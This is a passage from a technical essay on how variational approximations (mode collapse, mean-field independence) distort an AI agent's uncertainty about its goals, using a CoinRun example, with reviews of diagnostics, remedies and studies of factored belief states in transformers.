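### Similar errors with different causes

A MAP estimate also settles on one mode. In the example it would put *a − b* at exactly 3 or −3, while the reverse-KL fit has the correct variance of 1 within its mode. Li and Turner (2016) point out in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* that even the most extreme mode-seeking objective in their framework returns some uncertainty, unlike a MAP estimate.

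The MAP estimate and a Gaussian fitted by reverse KL can also settle on different modes. Suppose one goal has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1. The MAP estimate selects the first because its peak is about twice as tall. The Gaussian fits the second better, with a divergence of 0.36 nats compared with 1.20 for the first, because the divergence depends on a mode's total probability rather than its height.

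Posterior collapse, despite its name, is nearly the opposite error. It occurs in variational autoencoders, where one network, the encoder, maps each data point to an approximate posterior over compressed codes, and another, the decoder, reconstructs the data from a code. Sutherland (2023) explains in *Variational Inference and VAEs* that a powerful decoder may learn to produce good data without using the code. The encoder can then output the prior for every data point, which reduces the KL term in the ELBO to zero. The approximation has learned nothing about the code, but it is not falsely confident.

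*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the posterior collapses if and only if the data cannot identify the hidden variable. This contradicts the usual view that neural networks or the variational approximation cause the collapse. The original CoinRun example contains such a collapse, since the variance of *a − b* rightly stayed at its prior value.

Many papers call the loss of modes "mode collapse". Some researchers also use this phrase for diversity collapse in language models, where the outputs concentrate on a few answers. Diversity collapse describes a model's behaviour and can occur in a model that has no posterior.

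### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to change the variational family. Sheng and colleagues let the approximation rotate the axes before treating the unknowns as independent. In the CoinRun example, it could then use *a − b* and *a + b* in place of *a* and *b*, and a two-peaked distribution over *a − b* would no longer create impossible combinations.

Sheng and colleagues tested the method on 272 eruption times of the Old Faithful geyser, using a model that sorts the eruptions into two groups. Swapping the names of the groups changes nothing, so the exact posterior has two equal modes. In each of five runs, the ordinary mean-field fit gave one mode a probability of 0.000. The rotated version found both modes but misjudged their weights, giving the lower-weighted one 0.302 on average instead of the correct 0.5. They leave a general remedy for more than two modes to future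 work.

A second option is to change the divergence. Alpha-divergences form a continuous range that includes both directions of KL, so a user can choose a setting that penalises omissions more. These methods usually estimate the divergence from samples of q. If no sample falls in the missing mode, the estimate contains no information about it. Li and Turner prove that a finite number of samples biases their estimates towards ordinary variational inference. Geffner and Domke (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization*, found that the solutions were strongly biased towards those of reverse KL. Correcting the bias in high dimensions took an impractical amount of computation.

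Restarting the search from different points is simpler. Soletskyi and colleagues recommend it for problems with a moderate number of dimensions, since some starting points lead to both modes. Sheng and colleagues advise keeping the run with the highest ELBO. But if the approximating family can represent only one mode, keeping only that run discards every goal except the one that fits best.

Keeping all the distinct fits would be better. If each fit matches its mode exactly, its KL divergence is −ln w, where w is the mode's posterior weight, so its ELBO is log p(D) + ln w. The unknown log p(D) is the same for every fit, so the difference between two ELBOs gives the ratio of the modes' weights. A difference of 2.2 nats, for instance, means a ratio of about 9 to 1. The user can then recover the posterior by combining the fits in proportion to their modes' weights, provided that the restarts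 found every mode.

Deep ensembles apply the same idea to neural networks. They treat disagreement between networks trained from different starting weights as uncertainty, as in the scheme of 100 training runs described earlier. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared the predictions of networks trained in various ways. Networks from different starting points reached entirely different modes, while networks taken from a single training run made similar predictions, even when their weights differed greatly. The results supported the explanation that ensembles do well because popular variational methods tend to stay in one mode.

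These modes are different ways of making predictions, and that study did not check whether they correspond to different goals. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists further limits. An ensemble of five networks, a common size, needs five times the computing resources of one, which can be prohibitive for large models. Versions that need fewer resources share most of their weights and lose diversity, and the members of one popular variety compute nearly the same function. The review also cites evidence that in large models even nominally independent members can behave like far fewer. The share of members that reach a mode also need not match the mode's posterior probability, because a probable mode can be hard for training to find.

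### Detecting a missing mode

The most common checks on an approximation use samples from q. For each sample, the user computes the importance ratio, the density of p divided by the density of q. p can be unnormalised, because a constant factor does not affect the comparison. If the ratios are nearly equal, the approximation appears to fit well. If a few are far larger than the rest, q has too little probability in some region that it still samples.

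An approximation that matches only one mode can still pass this test. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) give the example of a posterior with two isolated modes of weights 0.8 and 0.2. If a Gaussian settles on one of them, the importance ratio is the same at every sample, either 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the mode. Their diagnostic measures how extreme the largest ratios are, so it returns its ideal value of 0. In the example of the two goals, the ratio would be almost exactly 0.5 throughout, and we could not tell from the samples that it should be 1.

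*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows that an approximation can score well while missing most of the target's probability. The target had eight modes in 16 dimensions, and the approximation reproduced only one, which held 13% of the probability. Its effective sample size, a standard score based on importance ratios with a maximum of 1, was about 0.99, although it missed the other 87%. Normalizing flows trained with reverse KL scored 0.91 to 0.97, although they covered only two of the eight modes and missed 78% to 87% of the probability. An approximation that fit the whole target poorly would have scored lower.

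These checks sometimes detect a missing mode. Yao and colleagues also fitted a model that classifies leukaemia patients by the activity of 7,129 genes. The mean-field approximation missed a mode in one of the parameters, and their diagnostic came out at 9.8, far above the warning level of 0.7. They argue that in practice, an approximation that misses a mode in one parameter usually also has visible errors in the joint distribution. The dangerous case is an approximation that fits one possible goal accurately and omits the others, because the checks may not detect the omission.

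Other checks bring in information from outside q:

- A researcher who has samples from the true posterior can compute forward criteria, which average over p. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a comparison of variational methods, explores these criteria and adds a score for how evenly an approximation covers a known list of modes. Both suit test problems whose answer is known in advance.
- Yao and colleagues propose drawing a true value from the prior, simulating data from it, fitting the approximation, and recording where the true value falls. Repeating this many times can expose modes that q misses, because the true values do not come from q. But the method measures average performance over simulated data sets. It also tests for a systematic bias in one direction, so it could pass an approximation that picks each of two symmetric goals half the time.
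- Xu's method searches for peaks of the posterior from many starting points, estimates the probability under each peak from its height and curvature, and compares the result with the share of q's samples nearby. On three test problems, it estimated the missing probability to within 0.02 on average, at less than 3% of the cost of training the approximation.

A search can still overlook a mode. In one of Xu's runs, 32 starting points led to only four of the eight modes. Eight starting points had found the same four, so the search looked complete, but the estimate of the missing probability was wrong by 0.29. Xu also proves that no method can rule out a missing mode by evaluating the posterior at a finite number of points. Another posterior could match the first at every point checked, to within the computer's precision, and still have most of its probability in a peak somewhere else.

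Even a partial search of a reward posterior takes a lot of computation, since each evaluation may require solving a planning problem. If a trained network only behaves as though it held a distribution over goals, the search may also lack a usable formula for the exact posterior.

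## How treating unknowns as independent distorts uncertainty

A mean-field approximation can get the width of a posterior wrong even when the posterior has a single peak and so no other modes to drop. In the original CoinRun posterior, for example, the weights *a* on reaching the coin and *b* on reaching the right-hand end have a correlation of −0.9. A mean-field approximation ignores this correlation because it treats the weights as independent. As a result, it is somewhat too uncertain about situations like those in training, and far too certain about situations where the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end.

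### The mean-field solution for a Gaussian posterior

Let the posterior be a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix C, which has the variances of the unknowns on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. The inverse of C is the precision matrix, Λ. Let the approximation q be a Gaussian with mean m and a separate variance sᵢ for each unknown. The reverse KL is then

KL(q||p) = ½ (μ − m)ᵀ Λ (μ − m) + ½ Σ (Λᵢᵢ sᵢ − ln sᵢ) + constant

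where the sum runs over the unknowns. The first term is zero when m = μ and positive otherwise, so the best fit has exactly the right means. In the second term, each variance appears on its own. The slope with respect to sᵢ is ½ (Λᵢᵢ − 1/sᵢ), which is zero when

sᵢ = 1/Λᵢᵢ

Each variance in the best fit is therefore the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix. As Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2025) explain in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, this reciprocal is the variance the unknown would have if all the others were known. It can't exceed the unknown's true variance, and it is smaller whenever the other unknowns carry information about this one.

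For the CoinRun weights, C has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of −0.9. Its determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the diagonal entries of Λ are 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and each weight's variance falls from 1 to 0.19. The variances of independent unknowns add whether the unknowns are added or subtracted, so *a + b* and *a − b* both get a variance of 0.38.

| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field ÷ exact |
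|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* alone | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| *a + b* | 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| *a − b* | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.1 |

As with the two-peaked posterior, reverse KL heavily penalises giving probability to combinations that training has made unlikely, which here are those where both weights are high or both are low. The best fit therefore shrinks until most of it lies on the ridge, ending up a little wider than the ridge and much shorter.

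In training, only *a + b* matters, and the mean-field fit overstates its variance by a factor of 1.9. When the coin is not at the right-hand end, the choice between them depends on *a − b*, and the fit understates its variance by a factor of ten. If the posterior mean of *a* is one point above that of *b*, the right-hand end has a 30% chance of being worth more than the coin under the exact posterior, but a 5% chance under the mean-field fit. The 5% figure could be low enough for a system to stop asking a person which one to pursue.

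### When the means are right

The means are exact here because the posterior is Gaussian. *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (Margossian and Saul, 2025) proves more generally that, under regularity conditions, variational inference recovers the mean of a posterior that is symmetric about a point, even if q treats dependent unknowns as independent. Symmetry alone is not enough. The two-peaked posterior over *a − b* in the previous section is symmetric about zero, but the best single Gaussian is centered at +3 or −3.

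Han and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*, show that in models with many independent observations, the centre of the mean-field fit agrees with the maximum likelihood estimate (the value that makes the data most probable), apart from differences that become negligible as data accumulate. However, the fit still understates the uncertainty. The problem is worse in models with hidden variables, such as the unobserved group that each data point belongs to, because the approximation also ignores how the parameters depend on those variables.

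These errors would often not affect a system that used only the means. For example, an agent that always pursued either the coin or the right-hand end, whichever had the higher expected value, would make the same choice under the mean-field fit as under the exact posterior. The errors matter for decisions that depend on the spread, such as whether to gather more evidence.

### Why the errors follow the training data

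The pattern in the CoinRun example is an instance of a general theorem from *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Bayesian linear regression, in which each output is a weighted sum of input features plus Gaussian noise of known variance σ². It assumes a spherical prior, meaning the weights start out independent with the same variance, 1/α. The CoinRun example meets these conditions, since both weights start with a variance of 1.9 and all of training counts as one noisy measurement of *a + b*.

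Their main theorem concerns the predictive variance, which is the variance of the weighted sum for a given input, leaving out the noise. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one. The proof also gives the size of the excess:

average excess = (σ²α / N) × (total exact variance of the weights − total mean-field variance of the weights)

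where N is the number of training points. In the CoinRun example, σ² is 0.21, α is 1/1.9 and N is 1, so the factor in front is 0.11. The total variances are 2 and 0.38. The excess is 0.11 × 1.62 = 0.18, which is the difference between 0.38 and 0.2 in the table. Since a mean-field fit never overstates the variance of a single weight, the excess can't be negative. The more the fit understates the variances of the individual weights, the more it overstates the uncertainty of predictions on the training data.

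Data make the posterior narrow in the directions where the inputs vary most. A mean-field fit treats *a* and *b* as independent, so it can't be narrow along *a + b* without also being narrow along *a − b*. Odgers and colleagues show that each mean-field variance is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances along the posterior's principal axes. A harmonic mean lies between the smallest and largest values but is pulled towards the smallest. If the variances are 0.2 for *a + b* and 3.8 for *a − b*, their harmonic mean is 0.38.

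They also show that for any Gaussian posterior, whatever the prior, the ratios of mean-field variance to exact variance along the posterior's principal axes (the eigenvectors of C) average exactly 1. A mean-field fit that understates the variance along one axis therefore has to overstate it along another. In the CoinRun example, the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1.

The ratios balance, but the errors can be very unequal. With two weights, the overstatement is always less than twofold, but the understatement has no limit. At a correlation of −0.99, the ratios would be 1.99 and 0.01.

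With more weights, the overstatement can also become large. If ten features, rather than two, always occurred together at the end of a level, and training again gave one measurement of their combined value with the same noise, the exact variance of the sum of the ten weights would be 0.21. The mean-field variance would be 0.19 for each weight and 1.9 for the sum, which overstates the exact variance about 9.1-fold. Along each of the other nine axes, the fit would understate the variance tenfold. The ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the ten axes, is (9.1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 1, as it should be.

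The common claim that variational inference underestimates variance is only partly true. A mean-field fit to a Gaussian posterior does underestimate the variance of each unknown taken separately. Odgers and colleagues confirm that it also underestimates the variance of predictions on average, if the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. But it overestimates that variance on average for inputs that resemble the training data, which are the ones developers are most likely to check. A developer who tested the CoinRun system on ordinary levels would find it slightly too cautious about the value of those levels, and might wrongly expect it to be cautious elsewhere too.

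### How far the theorem extends

The theorem about training inputs depends on the prior. It still holds when the weights have different prior variances, because rescaling the weights makes the variances equal without changing the quality of the approximation. But a prior in which the weights are correlated can reverse the result. If the agent started out almost sure that *a* and *b* were equal, and learned little about their sum from training, *a − b* would be the narrow direction and *a + b* the wide one. The mean-field fit would then understate the uncertainty in training.

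Reward learning also uses different evidence from linear regression. Under the Boltzmann model, a person's choice between two trajectories gives noisy information about the difference between the trajectories' rewards, not a measurement of either one, and the posterior is only roughly Gaussian. The "training inputs" are the differences in features between the options people compared. The theorem is a guide to what should happen in such cases, but it does not prove it.

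The assumption that the noise is known also matters. In *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) prove the theorem in a different way, then also choose the noise variance and the strength of the signal by maximizing the ELBO. The resulting noise variance is the average squared error on the training data plus the average predictive variance there. If a mean-field fit overstates the predictive variance, it attributes too much of the data to noise. It also makes the signal too weak, and the model fits the training data less closely than it would with a full covariance matrix.

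The means are then no longer exact, even in linear regression. In reward learning, the unreliability of people's choices is the closest equivalent to the noise variance. If the same bias carries over, a system that inferred people's reliability along with their goals would judge people less reliable than the evidence warrants.

### Tests on regression problems

Odgers and colleagues first tested their theory on an extreme version of the CoinRun problem. All the features had the same value in every training input, so the data were informative about only one direction. With two weights, the mean-field predictions for new inputs of the same kind were close to the exact ones. With 1,024 weights, they were almost the same as the prior, as if there had been no training data, while the exact posterior stayed narrow.

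Across 10,000 repetitions with 1,024 weights, the mean-field predictions, which overstated the uncertainty, also scored far worse than those of the MAP estimate, which ignored it.

This happens through dilution, because each mean-field variance averages over one direction that the data inform and 1,023 that they do not. The researchers prove that the predictive variance returns to its prior value as the number of weights, P, grows, but the proof holds only if the exact variance in the informed direction shrinks more slowly than 1/P. In the example with ten features, that exact variance shrinks at about 1/P, so the variance of each weight stays at 0.19 instead of returning to 1.9, though the overstatement still grows with the number of features.

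They then fitted a smooth curve with a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions. The exact predictions were much the same with 16 functions as with 1,024. The mean-field predictions matched the exact ones well with 16 functions but had far too much variance with 1,024.

The experiments on real data used several standard regression problems with 500 functions each. The mean-field covariance matrix was multiplied by a number T, called the temperature, and the best T was the one that brought the predictions closest to the exact ones. The experiments covered 15 ways of splitting each data set and several measures of closeness. For the training data and for similar test data, the best T was below 1, so the mean-field fit was too wide. For test data from a different range of one feature, the best T was always higher, and often above 1.

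No single temperature corrects both errors. In the CoinRun example, setting T to 0.53 gives *a + b* the right variance but leaves the variance of *a − b* too small by a factor of 19. Setting T to 10 corrects *a − b* but makes the variance of *a + b* too large by the same factor. Developers who tuned the temperature on ordinary levels would therefore make the system even more overconfident when the coin moved.

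The evidence for neural networks is more limited. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on a simple wave-shaped curve, using a mean-field method designed for deep learning. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the network with 512-unit layers was much less certain near the data than the one with 16-unit layers. The theory predicts this difference, but this is a single comparison on a toy problem, and the researchers call the extension to deep learning a conjecture in their conference slides.

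### What each divergence gets right

Any independent distribution will make some error here, even if reverse KL is replaced with another divergence. Under independence, *a + b* and *a − b* have the same variance, which is the variance of *a* plus the variance of *b*. The true variances are 0.2 and 3.8, so no independent distribution can match both. The choice of divergence only determines the shared value.

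Minimising forward KL instead gives each unknown its true marginal distribution, meaning its distribution when the others are ignored. This is because the logarithm of an independent q is a sum with one term for each unknown, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each. For the CoinRun weights, both variances stay at 1, and *a + b* and *a − b* both get a variance of 2. This is ten times too large for *a + b* and 1.9 times too small for *a − b*, whereas under reverse KL the two factors are swapped. If the mean of *a* is one point higher than that of *b*, the forward-KL fit gives the right-hand end a 24% chance of being worth more. The correct figure is 30%, and reverse KL gives only 5%.

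Margossian and colleagues prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable. They consider three measures of uncertainty:

- the marginal variances, which are the diagonal entries of C
- the marginal precisions, which are the diagonal entries of Λ
- the generalised variance, which is the determinant of C and summarises the overall spread in one number.

If the covariance matrix of q is diagonal and that of p is not, q can match at most one of these three measures. The theorem holds however q was chosen, and neither distribution has to be Gaussian. Its condition is slightly narrower than the one in the paper's summary, which refers to any p that does not factorise. Unknowns can depend on each other without being correlated, like the two coordinates of a random point on a circle. The covariance matrix of p is then diagonal, and an independent q could match all three measures.

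For Gaussians, the researchers also work out which measure each divergence gets right. Besides KL and alpha-divergences, they consider score-based divergences, which compare the slopes of the log densities. Applied to the CoinRun posterior, their formulas give these results:

| Divergence minimised | Variance of each weight (exact: 1) | Variance of *a + b* (exact: 0.2) and *a − b* (exact: 3.8) | Measure that is right |
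|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse score-based | 0.10 | 0.21 | none |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 0.38 | marginal precisions |
| Alpha-divergence, α = ½ | 0.44 | 0.87 | generalised variance |
| Forward KL | 1 | 2 | marginal variances |
| Forward score-based | 1.81 | 3.62 | none |

The variances increase down the table, and Margossian and colleagues prove that this order holds for every Gaussian posterior with correlated unknowns. There is always some alpha-divergence that gets the generalised variance right, but the value of α that does so depends on the posterior. The score-based divergences happen to come close to one of the two combinations here, but with three or more strongly correlated unknowns, they can assign an unknown zero or infinite variance.

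A fit can also look accurate on one measure while being badly wrong on another. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-Off*, describe a case in which the fit understates every individual variance by a constant factor, yet its error in the entropy (the logarithm of the generalised variance, up to constants) becomes negligible per unknown as the number of unknowns grows. Shrinking each variance lowers the entropy and ignoring the correlations raises it, so the two errors nearly cancel.

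In this example, forward KL is the safer of the two KL divergences for a system that has to act when the coin is not at the right-hand end. Designers usually can't minimise it unless they can simulate goals and behaviour, as they did for the goal-inference network described earlier.

### Restoring the correlations

The simplest remedy is a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which would match the CoinRun posterior exactly. The drawback is the size of the matrix. Twenty weights require only 210 distinct variances and covariances, so there is little reason to use a mean-field approximation for a reward function with a few dozen features. A network with a million parameters would require about 500 billion distinct entries.

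A common compromise, called low-rank plus diagonal, stores a few shared directions of variation plus a separate variance for most of the unknowns. Harvey and colleagues prove that this structure still overstates the predictive variance on the training data unless it can represent the exact covariance matrix. Fixing the separate variances at a tiny value reverses the error. The model then overestimates the signal relative to the noise and overfits.

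Another option, used in *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023), is to treat only some of the unknowns as independent. The paper's measure of an approximation is the smallest ratio of approximate to exact variance across all weighted sums of the unknowns. This ratio is 0.1 for the mean-field fit to the CoinRun weights, and it would be 1 if the approximation modeled *a* and *b* jointly. The rotation that Sheng and colleagues use against lost modes would also work, because *a + b* and *a − b* are independent in this posterior. Both methods require a way to find out which unknowns to model jointly or which combinations of them are independent. A trained network that kept separate beliefs about its goals would not necessarily make this error, since those beliefs might be about groups or combinations of unknowns that are independent of each other.

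#### Correcting a finished fit

Linear response methods keep the mean-field fit and recover the correlations from how its means shift when the posterior is changed slightly. *Covariance Matrices and Influence Scores for Mean Field Variational Bayes* (2015) describes adding a small multiple t of one unknown to the log posterior, which slightly favours higher values of that unknown, and measuring how far each mean in the fit shifts. For the exact posterior, the shift in an unknown's mean per unit of t equals its covariance with the unknown that was added. Mean-field means are often accurate even when the variances are not, so their shifts can be accurate too.

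In the CoinRun example, nudging the log posterior in favour of *a* raises the mean of *a* by t and lowers the mean of *b* by 0.9t. Linear response thus recovers the variance of 1 and the covariance of −0.9 exactly, even though the fit has neither. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2015), in *Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes*, derive a formula that gives the corrected covariances without refitting for a wide class of approximations, and report accurate results on simulated and real data. Correcting every pair of unknowns still produces a full covariance matrix, with the same storage problem. Because the nudges are tiny, they reveal only the shape of the peak that the fit has found, so linear response will not recover another possible goal that the fit has dropped.

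Han and Yang propose a different correction, based on the bootstrap. They give the data points random weights, refit the approximation, and record its mean. They repeat this many times and use the spread of the means to estimate the true uncertainty. Each repetition requires a full fit, but the repetitions can run in parallel.

This bootstrap method would fail badly on the CoinRun problem. Every training level gives information only about *a + b*, so the mean of *a − b* would stay at its prior value however the levels were weighted. The method would therefore assign no uncertainty to *a − b*, the quantity that training left most uncertain. The theory behind it covers models in which enough data would determine every parameter, but often no amount of the available data would determine an AI system's goals.

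#### Paying for dependence

Wu and Blei (2026), in *Extending Mean-Field Variational Inference via Entropic Regularization*, let the user choose how much dependence to keep. Their method searches over all distributions, but subtracts a penalty from the ELBO:

ELBO(q) − λ KL(q || product of q's marginals)

The penalty measures how far q is from treating the unknowns as independent. With λ at zero the best q is the exact posterior, and as λ grows it approaches the mean-field fit. For a Gaussian posterior, the solution follows from a short equation. In the CoinRun example it gives these variances:

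| λ | Variance of *a + b* | Variance of *a − b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0.20 | 3.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| ∞ (mean-field) | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Wu and Blei suggest setting λ to the number of unknowns as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. Here λ would be 2, and the variance of *a − b* would still be less than a quarter of its true value. Their results show a similar shortfall for a classic data set on the effect of tutoring in eight schools, which they analysed using a model with ten unknowns. The slope of the line relating the estimated effects in two of the schools was 0.52 in the exact posterior and 0.19 in the mean-field fit. It was 0.34 with λ at 1, but only 0.24 at the suggested value of 10.

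The algorithm takes longer to run for smaller values of λ, but the number of unknowns is a greater obstacle. If the algorithm represents each unknown by 20 sample points, a single update for 12 unknowns averages over 20¹¹ (about 200 trillion) combinations. Wu and Blei therefore divided the 12 regression coefficients in one test into four groups of three. The amount of computation grows much more slowly if each unknown depends directly on only a few others.

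The practical version of the algorithm also takes the marginals from an earlier approximation and adds only the dependence between them. If it started from the mean-field variances of 0.19, the variance of *a − b* would be only 0.76 even with a perfect negative correlation, a fifth of the true value. Wu and Blei therefore recommend starting from marginals that are too wide, such as those from expectation propagation, rather than too narrow.

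## Whether trained networks hold beliefs in separate parts

Premise 2 of the argument could hold for a trained network if its beliefs about goals kept a separate distribution for each unknown, as a mean-field approximation does. The closest evidence concerns networks' beliefs about the hidden process that produces their data, rather than about goals. When that process is artificial, researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe and compare this with the network's internal activity.

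### Reading a belief from a network's activations

The simplest such process is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Suppose a source emits the letter A 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% of the time in state 2, and has a 10% chance of switching states after each letter. An observer who starts with even odds and sees an A should raise the probability of state 1 to 82%, then lower it to 75% to allow for a possible switch. This running posterior over the hidden state is the observer's belief state. It contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future, so a network that predicts the next symbol benefits from tracking it.

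Researchers look for belief states in a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each step. In a transformer, they usually use the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They use linear regression to predict the exact belief state from weighted sums of the activations, then test the predictions on data left out of the fit. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

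*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported the first clear match. The source had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states formed a fractal. A linear projection of the trained network's activations closely resembled this fractal.

### Five hidden factors

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested sources with several hidden parts. They ran five processes, or factors, side by side and merged their outputs into one of 432 tokens at each step. Nothing in the data indicated that a token had parts. Each factor's belief state has three components that must satisfy one constraint, so two numbers are enough to specify it. (Three factors are hidden Markov models. The other two are quantum-inspired processes that no finite hidden Markov model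 can reproduce.)

An observer could track this source with either a joint belief or a factored one. A joint belief assigns a probability to every combination of the factors' components, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. A factored belief keeps five separate distributions, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, but like a mean-field approximation, it cannot represent dependence between the factors.

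Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the tokens and counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The joint belief would need 135 directions and the factored belief 10. The networks settled at 11, and linear regression recovered all five belief states. Networks wide enough to hold the joint belief gave similar results. The researchers also varied one factor at a time. The activations for the five factors took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so each belief had a nearly separate set of directions.

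Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward, showed the same result less clearly. A plain recurrent network with 32 units used about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 units used about 16. LSTMs, which have a more elaborate memory, already used more dimensions at 32 units. But even a recurrent network with 256 units, enough to represent the joint belief, ended up much closer to the factored prediction.

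These results do not yet support premise 2, because the factored belief was exact. The factors were independent, so an observer lost nothing by tracking them separately. An observer also loses nothing if the factors are only conditionally independent, meaning that once the observer has seen the tokens, learning one factor's state gives no further information about the others. Shai and colleagues tested this case with a chain in which each factor's behaviour depended on the outputs of earlier ones. The networks again used about 10 dimensions, and the variational family again contained the true posterior.

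### When separate beliefs lose information

A further test added noise by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. This broke conditional independence because the observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and that doubt links the factors.

For example, suppose a source has two switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and sends a token that reports the state of both. With probability 20%, the channel replaces the token with one of the other three. If the observer receives "both on", the exact posterior gives that combination 80% and each of the others 6.7%. If the observer then learns that the first switch is off, it can infer that the token was replaced and that the second switch is equally likely to be on or off. A factored belief can't make this inference, because evidence about one switch never changes its distribution for the other.

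| Belief after the token "both on" | Probability that a given switch is off | Probability that the second is off, once the first turns out to be off |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 13% | 50% |
| Factored, with the exact marginals | 13% | 13% |
| Mean-field fit by reverse KL | 10% | 10% |

Shai and colleagues trained networks at noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With noise of up to 5%, they stayed close to the factored pattern. With more noise they slowly expanded, as the networks learned to use information that the factored form discards. Even at the highest noise level, the final pattern looked more factored than joint. (The networks were 120 units wide, too narrow for the complete joint belief, but they had ample room to go beyond ten dimensions.)

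This is the experiment's best evidence for premise 2. For part of training, and throughout training at low noise, the networks had beliefs from a family that excluded the exact posterior. But the restriction loosened when it reduced training accuracy enough. If the same pattern held for goals, training on ordinary CoinRun levels would do little to correct a factored belief, because those levels never require a choice between the coin and the right-hand end.

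The test gives less support to premise 4, which says that the resulting distribution is too narrow or otherwise wrong. A factored belief need not understate the uncertainty about each part. The one that minimises forward KL, in the second row of the table, keeps the exact marginals, as it did for the CoinRun weights. Only the reverse-KL fit in the third row understates the uncertainty about each switch. Counting dimensions can't distinguish between these two rows. Next-token prediction doesn't determine which row applies either, because the forward KL it minimises is between distributions over tokens rather than hidden states.

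### Agents that respond to each other

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied sources made up of interacting agents. In the simplest case, each of two agents perceives the other's last action, updates its own hidden state and then acts. The agents influence each other only through their actions, so an observer who sees every action can track each agent separately without losing information, provided that the observer's initial beliefs about them are independent.

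The paper also proves that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents in such a loop. Separate beliefs in a network therefore show that the network found a compact way to divide the process, not that its data came from separate agents.

In small transformers trained on these loops, regression recovered each agent's belief state with an R² of at least 0.992. But with the agents' roles swapped, the R² was already at least 0.83 before training, probably because an untrained network still passes on recent tokens, which reveal much of the belief state in such short sequences. Training greatly reduced the remaining error. Even when regression can recover a belief state, however, the network may not use it to make predictions.

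Ehrlich and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs directly. They took the belief about one agent from a different sequence, wrote it into the activations, and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. They then calculated what an ideal observer with this mixed pair of beliefs would predict. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the networks' unedited predictions and the ideal observer's. Partial edits produced intermediate predictions that were also close to the ideal ones. The networks thus used both beliefs, and the researchers could change one largely independently of the other.

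The edits worked less well on some processes. In one loop that included an agent called a simple nonunifilar source, they closed 74% and 90% of the gap, depending on which agent's belief the researchers changed. In the other such loop, the figures were 69% and −41%. The negative number means that the edited network was further from the target than the unedited one. A more careful edit, which avoided the directions that encode the other agent, raised −41% to only 14%. The cause of the failures is unknown, but overlap between the two beliefs' directions does not explain them, since the edits worked well in other loops with similar overlap.

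Separate beliefs take fewer numbers to represent than a joint belief, and the difference grows with the number of agents. In a version of the game "telephone", where each agent passes messages to the next, a joint belief about five agents would take 59,048 numbers, while a factored belief, which has a separate part for each agent, would take 40. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions in the trained networks' activations differed by at most one from the number predicted for factored beliefs.

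#### Hiding one agent's actions

The separation breaks down if the observer sees only one agent's actions, which Ehrlich and colleagues call coarse-graining. Each possible hidden message is evidence about both the sender's state and the receiver's reaction, so uncertainty about the message makes the two states dependent. In one family of processes, coarse-graining raised the dimension of the exact belief from 8 to about 22, even though the observer received less information.

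Trained networks changed in the same direction. Their activations needed 16 dimensions on average when the data included both agents' actions, and 27 or 28 when the researchers hid one agent's actions. The number rose in all ten comparisons, though in one case by only two. The measure is rough, since even the networks given both agents' actions used twice as many dimensions as the exact belief. The difference was also not consistent when the researchers counted only the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variation.

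Evidence about goals often resembles the coarse-grained case. In CoinRun, for example, the agent sees only a total reward, so the two weights are correlated in the exact posterior. Ehrlich and colleagues' results suggest that a network can learn to represent such a dependence when it helps with the training task, which counts against assuming that premise 2 always holds.

### Larger models and more natural text

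The networks in both studies were small and trained only on synthetic data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary language models with up to nine billion parameters. Each model read 20,000 symbols generated by a hidden Markov model. The study used 40 such sources, 30 of them designed for it. With no further training, the models' activations encoded the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing a different belief into the activations shifted the next prediction to match it.

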